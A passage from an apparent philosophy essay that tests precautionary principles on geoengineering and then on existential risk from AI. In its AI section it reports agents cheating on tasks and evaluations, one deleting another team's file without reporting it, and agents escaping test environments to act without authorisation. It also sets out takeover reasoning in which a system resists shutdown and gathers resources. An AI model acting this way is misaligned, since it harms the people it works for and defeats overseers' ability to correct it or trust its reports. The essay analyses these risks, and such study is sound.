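Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is better suited to comparing one catastrophe with another, because it is partly based on expected value and so lets people with rough probabilities compare the dangers. Sunstein also gives a political reason for precaution: politicians may delay without justification when the costs are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future, which describes climate policy well. Hartzell-Nichols's principle is better at excluding far-fetched threats, since Sunstein's requires only that a threat be possible.

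Gardiner defends a restricted version of maximin. Without restrictions, the rule can be absurdly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first to avoid the 5, even if the 15 is 99 per cent likely. Gardiner, adapting criteria from John Rawls, therefore applies maximin only under four conditions:

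- People have no reliable way to know the likelihoods.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's version explains better than Hartzell-Nichols's why precaution can be rational, because it identifies what people would give up and why they can do without it. If a crash programme would leave everyone with a decent life, extra wealth is not worth risking a catastrophe. But Gardiner's principle, like hers, gives no guidance in an emergency where every option could end in catastrophe. It requires an acceptable guaranteed minimum, and in that case no option provides one.

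Daniel Steel's proportionality requirement has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a precautionary principle must not recommend against the same precaution that it recommends. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Hartzell-Nichols's exception for dangerous remedies serves much the same purpose as consistency. Efficiency adds guidance on cost, which she leaves to the implementation stage.

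Steel's approach can also give a consistent answer in the emergency, because people can adjust its knowledge condition. They set a safety target and then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent result. In the example without the crash programme, a low standard counts both warming and termination shock as threats, so the principle recommends aerosols against the first and forbids them because of the second. If people raise the standard until a 10 per cent danger counts and a 1 per cent danger does not, the contradiction disappears and aerosols become a permitted precaution. This flexibility is useful, but supporters of a scheme could set the standard just high enough to ignore its dangers. That is harder to do under Hartzell-Nichols's fixed condition.

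### Is catastrophe the right threshold?

Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that writers on precaution rarely explain what a catastrophe is. Steel counts climate change as potentially catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm, but denies that a carbon tax costing 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050 would be an economic catastrophe. Manson accepts that most people would agree on both cases, but argues that two easy cases do not make the concept clear, and asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Hartzell-Nichols does more than Steel to meet this complaint, since some of her eight conditions specify what counts as a catastrophe, but comparing different kinds of catastrophe remains difficult.

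Rechnitzer goes further and rejects catastrophe as the threshold, drawing on an argument from the philosopher Dominic Roser. Roser argues that because damage is a matter of degree, the strength of the response should be too. A sharp threshold can also distort choices. One policy might carry a small chance of catastrophe but very probably bring huge benefits, while another carries a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe but would almost certainly do serious damage. Anyone who gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe must prefer the second policy.

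Rechnitzer adopted human rights as the threshold after also considering environmental harm, irreversible harm and harm to human health. Rights explain why imposing a risk on others is worse than taking one oneself, since people can waive only their own rights. They also cover harms that a catastrophe principle misses. For example, large-scale solar geoengineering would probably reduce rainfall in monsoon regions. If farmers there lost their livelihoods so that other people could stay cool, this could violate the farmers' rights even if the total damage fell well short of a catastrophe.

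Hartzell-Nichols has two replies. Her principle does not give catastrophe absolute priority, and she leaves room for separate principles about lesser harms. Rights violations also vary in number and severity, so a rights threshold does not avoid Roser's problem entirely. A rights threshold would also make the problem of emergencies worse. Almost every large policy threatens somebody's rights, while few threaten a catastrophe, so people would more often find that no option passed.

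### Is it still a principle?

The philosopher Per Sandin complains that precautionary procedures leave no recognizable principle. Martin Peterson adds that a principle has normative content only if it gives a precise instruction for every set of facts. Hartzell-Nichols's principle fails that standard because her framework leaves decision-makers to judge each threat separately. The usual reply is that Peterson is describing a rule, whereas a principle can leave its application to judgement.

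European law illustrates Sandin's worry. According to Davies and Vinders, the precautionary principle requires EU decision-makers to survey the relevant science as completely as possible before they act. For geoengineering, that means examining the risks of researching and not researching it, and of deploying and not deploying it. Any restriction must be no stricter than necessary, and officials must review it as knowledge improves, so a permanent ban would be unlawful. But which risks to accept is largely a political decision, so two governments could comply fully and still reach opposite conclusions about geoengineering.

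Hartzell-Nichols's principle is more definite than that. If heavy aerosol cooling threatens catastrophe and a safer precaution is available, the cooling is inappropriate, however careful the procedure. Her framework leaves room for judgement about whether those two conditions hold, and most of the disagreement about geoengineering is over that question.

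## Whether the principle extends to existential risk from AI

Nobody appears to have applied Hartzell-Nichols's principle to AI. She wrote about climate change, so applying it to AI means extrapolating from her conditions, and she might not accept the extension.

The nearest arguments use less demanding principles. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to argue that the worst possible outcomes of AI development justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the threat. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies a rule from ordinary safety practice: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Unlike Hartzell-Nichols's principle, neither requires people to understand how AI would cause the disaster.

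### Extinction and the lost future

Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so it easily meets her harm condition. But her principle covers harm to people, while many writers on existential risk also count the loss of humanity's future. Nick Bostrom's definition, for example, includes any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential of intelligent life from Earth. In *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), Hilary Greaves surveys definitions based on lost potential and on lost expected value.

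Some existential catastrophes might therefore fall outside Hartzell-Nichols's principle. Suppose AI systems ran a world in which people lived long and contented lives but had so few children that humanity slowly died out. An enormous future would be lost, but it would be hard to name anyone who had suffered a catastrophic harm.

Other outcomes are easier to include because they would gravely harm the people living through them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, count it as an existential catastrophe if AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Vredenburgh, replying to them in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, would add a world in which AI systems take so many resources that the average human life becomes unacceptably bad.

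Her principle also covers disasters that are not existential. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a hundred million people, humanity would probably recover, but the attack would still be a catastrophe by any standard low enough to include climate change.

The two views also rank disasters differently. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Killing the last 1 per cent matters far more than killing the first 99 to someone who counts the lost future, but to someone who counts only harm to people, it adds 80 million deaths to nearly eight billion. Hartzell-Nichols's principle therefore gives people a strong reason to prevent extinction, but much less reason to rank it far above every other great disaster.

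### Do people understand the mechanism?

Her knowledge condition requires that the mechanism of a catastrophe be understood and that the conditions for it be accumulating. Whether AI meets this condition depends partly on the kind of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two kinds. In a *decisive* catastrophe, a superintelligent system abruptly destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. In an *accumulative* one, many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

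The usual argument for a decisive catastrophe describes a mechanism. Intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a very capable system could have goals its makers never intended. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and gather resources, and therefore to remove people who might switch it off. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine built to make as many paper clips as possible gets rid of humans both for this reason and because it can use their atoms.

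Recent tests support the first part of this account, that systems pursue something other than what people wanted. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It records how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

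Other evidence supports this. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested tried at least sometimes to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Agents have also left their test environments and taken unauthorized actions online.

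Deleting a colleague's file is still far less serious than ending humanity. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the inference that a model which cheats when little is at stake will cause worse problems when the stakes are higher. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

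But nobody has observed the later steps. A system would have to pursue a harmful goal persistently, hide it from everyone checking, gain enough power to overcome human resistance, and then kill people or subjugate them permanently. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the destruction would come from weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment, and instead ask sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. This challenge is a good test of optimism, but failing to answer it would show only that destruction is possible, which is not enough to satisfy Hartzell-Nichols's knowledge condition. Their reasons for expecting a conflict are more useful here. They argue that resources are scarce and that people plan to keep AI under control, so a system with different goals would have a reason to resist.

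Someone who thinks this is enough could point out that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. But people know that grandmasters beat beginners because they have seen it happen many times.

It is also unclear how much the conditions are accumulating. AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, but some of the newest ones cheat very little, although this is only weak reassurance. In an exchange quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an OpenAI employee known as roon agrees that low cheating rates do not show that a model is aligned, meaning that its goals match what people intend, but maintains that GPT-6 Astra is more aligned than an earlier model. We can measure the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, but we have no comparable measure of how close AI systems are to being able to take control.

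An accumulative catastrophe fits the knowledge condition more easily. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2035, people use convincing fakes to manipulate elections, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and trading algorithms destabilize markets. Each problem aggravates the others. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Several of these problems already exist in milder forms, and Kasirzadeh compares their growth to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

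The claim that society could never recover is the weak point in this scenario. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need models of how the disruptions interact and warning signs that a threshold is near. But Hartzell-Nichols's harm condition doesn't require the damage to be permanent. A long blackout across three continents could kill millions of people even if society eventually recovered.

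Her knowledge condition is therefore easiest to meet for AI catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Whether the risk of extinction meets it depends largely on how complete the account of the mechanism has to be. A strict reading would require direct evidence of every step, which AI lacks, but evidence of the last steps might arrive only with the disaster. A more lenient reading, which requires only good evidence for the first steps and a coherent argument for the rest, would cover AI, though it might also cover some threats that deserve less attention. The lenient reading is easier to defend, because the strict one would make precaution useless against any disaster that can happen only once. Even the lenient reading should require people to test whichever steps they can, such as whether AI systems hide what they are doing.

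This would also help with a problem that Rubin describes in *Beneficial Precaution*. Policy makers cannot easily follow the technical arguments, and some specialists predict a catastrophe while others dismiss it as science fiction. Policy makers can ask which steps in the mechanism the two sides dispute and what would settle the dispute, rather than counting the experts on each side.

### Halting or slowing development

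If the threat meets her conditions, people must take appropriate precautions. The most obvious is to stop building more powerful systems, or to build them more slowly. A worldwide halt would prevent a takeover by future systems for as long as it lasted, though not the harm that existing ones can do. But a halt would be hard to achieve. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no single participant can stop, since a ban needs worldwide agreement and every participant wants the benefits of advanced AI.

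A company acting alone achieves much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. That gives the world almost no extra time, but the delay might still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's own model safer, which the forecast does not measure.

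Her exception for dangerous remedies applies to a halt too. A halt would delay medical discoveries until too late for some people who are now ill, among other serious losses. These losses are not a new threat of catastrophe, so they belong in the decision about cost. It is more worrying that countries might go to war to enforce a ban, but whether this is a credible threat depends on how they enforce it. A negotiated and verified halt carries much less danger than one that some countries impose on others by force.

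A halt by only the most careful companies is harder to defend. If they stopped for years, less careful competitors would probably take the lead, and the wide range in Gray Swan's results suggests that it matters who builds the most powerful systems. This is a reason to make a halt as broad as possible, but it is a weak objection to a six-week delay.

Some philosophers argue that safety measures can themselves increase the danger:

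1. Every safety measure will fail eventually.
2. The more powerful an AI system is when its safeguards fail, the more harm it will do.
3. Safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail, because people keep building and using systems that seem safe.
4. Safety measures therefore make the expected harm worse.

A climber who is bound to fall sooner or later is in a similar position, since better equipment only means falling from higher up.

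One reply is that failure may not be inevitable. Cappelen and colleagues give the first step some support by arguing that arbitrarily powerful systems would need arbitrarily reliable safeguards. But a safeguard only has to last until the dangerous period ends. Another reply is that some measures limit the damage when a system fails, for instance by restricting what it can access. The third step also doesn't apply to a halt, which stops systems from becoming more powerful. So the argument is strongest against measures that people treat as permission to build more powerful systems. A safety test that served mainly to justify the next, more dangerous model would be hard to call an appropriate precaution.

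There are also objections to using the argument to support weak safeguards, in the hope that small accidents would frighten people into stopping in time. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using accidents, when they happen, to win support for a ban. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately allowed accidents for this purpose would be using the victims as a mere means. The accident would also have to be bad enough to bring about a ban without being bad enough to end humanity. An accumulative catastrophe may give no useful warning. Before the financial crisis, banks ran down their cash reserves for years, but the system looked sound until it reached a tipping point, because banks could borrow from one another whenever they ran short.

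### When each step looks safe

Vredenburgh's main objection to precautionary principles, which draws on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, is that they don't specify whether to judge a single decision or the series it belongs to. Any single release of a slightly better AI system adds very little danger. Judged alone, it falls below any reasonable threshold for precaution, and since the system will probably be useful, a precautionary principle may even favour releasing it. But the whole series of releases may be very dangerous, so judging the series leads to the opposite conclusion.

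Suppose each of 100 releases has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. A rule that requires precautions only when the danger exceeds 1 per cent would require none for any single release. The cumulative risk passes 1 per cent at the eleventh release, but that release is no more dangerous than the tenth. In practice the threshold is also vague, so nobody can identify the release that crosses it.

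Real releases are not independent. If they all share one flaw that either causes a catastrophe with the first release or never does, the total risk stays close to 0.1 per cent. But if each system is more powerful than the last, the risk per release may rise, and the total could be much higher than 9.5 per cent.

Hartzell-Nichols's principle withstands Vredenburgh's criticism better than the general version does. It applies to threats, and its knowledge condition concerns a process in which the conditions for harm accumulate. The principle applies to climate change even though no single tonne of carbon dioxide threatens catastrophe. By the same reasoning, people should assess the danger from AI development as a whole and then decide who must do what about it.

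That still leaves the question of what belongs to the series. Including every program that helps people fill in tax forms would be absurd, but a threshold based on computing power or measured abilities will leave out some systems that turn out to matter. The duty is also harder to divide than it is for emissions. Governments can cap total carbon dioxide and share it out in tonnes, but nobody knows how to share out a limit on catastrophic danger among AI companies. Vredenburgh recommends tests like central banks' stress tests to examine how well society could withstand shocks from AI. These would at least let people judge the series without assigning a figure to each release.

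Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose a wide enough scope, given how short-sighted they have been about the climate. This prediction is fair, but it is a criticism of politicians more than of the principle.

### The black hole challenge

Even if people agree that the threat calls for precaution, they have to decide how much to give up for it. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, calls this the price of precaution, which includes direct spending, any new risks the precaution creates, and benefits that are lost or delayed. With ordinary risks, making a decision eventually matters more than learning a little more. When the possible harm is the end of everything valuable, that point never seems to arrive. There is always another reason to investigate further or add a safeguard, so the risk absorbs all available time and money, like a black hole. Daniel Steel's efficiency requirement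 does not help, because it does not specify what level of safety people should aim for.

Munthe compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, and asks why people who worry about existential risks are not all attending mass. Olle Häggström, who writes on existential risk, has made three replies, which Munthe rejects:

- *The many gods objection.* Häggström raises this familiar objection against the wager. Munthe answers that it counts against existential risk arguments too, since there are many imaginable ways for humanity to end, and preparing for one uses up resources needed for the others.
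- *The quality of the evidence.* Häggström holds that the likelihoods behind existential risks have better support than those behind religious doctrines. Munthe answers that any cut-off would be arbitrary, and that deciding how good the evidence must be already involves deciding how much to spend on improving it.
- *Modesty.* According to Häggström, people concerned about existential risks want only a moderate amount of investigation. Munthe doubts this, since Bostrom calls for making existential risk a global priority, and adds that they would still have to explain why a moderate amount is enough.

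Häggström's reply about evidence is stronger than Munthe allows, at least in Hartzell-Nichols's form. Her test excludes Pascal's hell and most imaginary disasters without using an arbitrary probability. Munthe is right that someone must still decide how much evidence of a mechanism is enough, as the dispute about AI shows, but her test greatly reduces the number of black holes.

Once a threat has passed the test, her conditions set no limit on spending to prevent it. The limit comes from outside the principle, because weightier duties, such as feeding people, can still override the duty to take precautions. Counting only harm to people makes that limit easier to find. Suppose a measure reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and a government can compare that with what the same money would do in hospitals.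 If the government also counts ten thousand trillion future people, the expected gain is ten billion lives, which almost no other project can match.

Munthe suggests two ways of limiting what we give up for the sake of precaution. One is to identify an option that is good enough, after which any precaution that requires a greater sacrifice becomes much harder to justify. Munthe thinks the standard should be absolute, because the least bad of several terrible options may not be good enough. But nobody has worked out what the standard would be, and people would disagree about the standard for AI as much as they disagree about the danger.

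The other way is practical, and Munthe slightly prefers it. People are reluctant to begin huge projects with no clear end, and they find it hard to stop once they have begun. So they should set end points and exit points in advance, even if the exact choice is somewhat arbitrary. Hartzell-Nichols's framework could include such limits at the implementation stage.

Anthropic's measures in November 2026 included a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and a pause on general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The 14-day wait is easier to plan around and harder to prolong indefinitely. The pause fits Hartzell-Nichols's principle better, because the duty to take precautions does not expire on a fixed date if the threat still meets her conditions.
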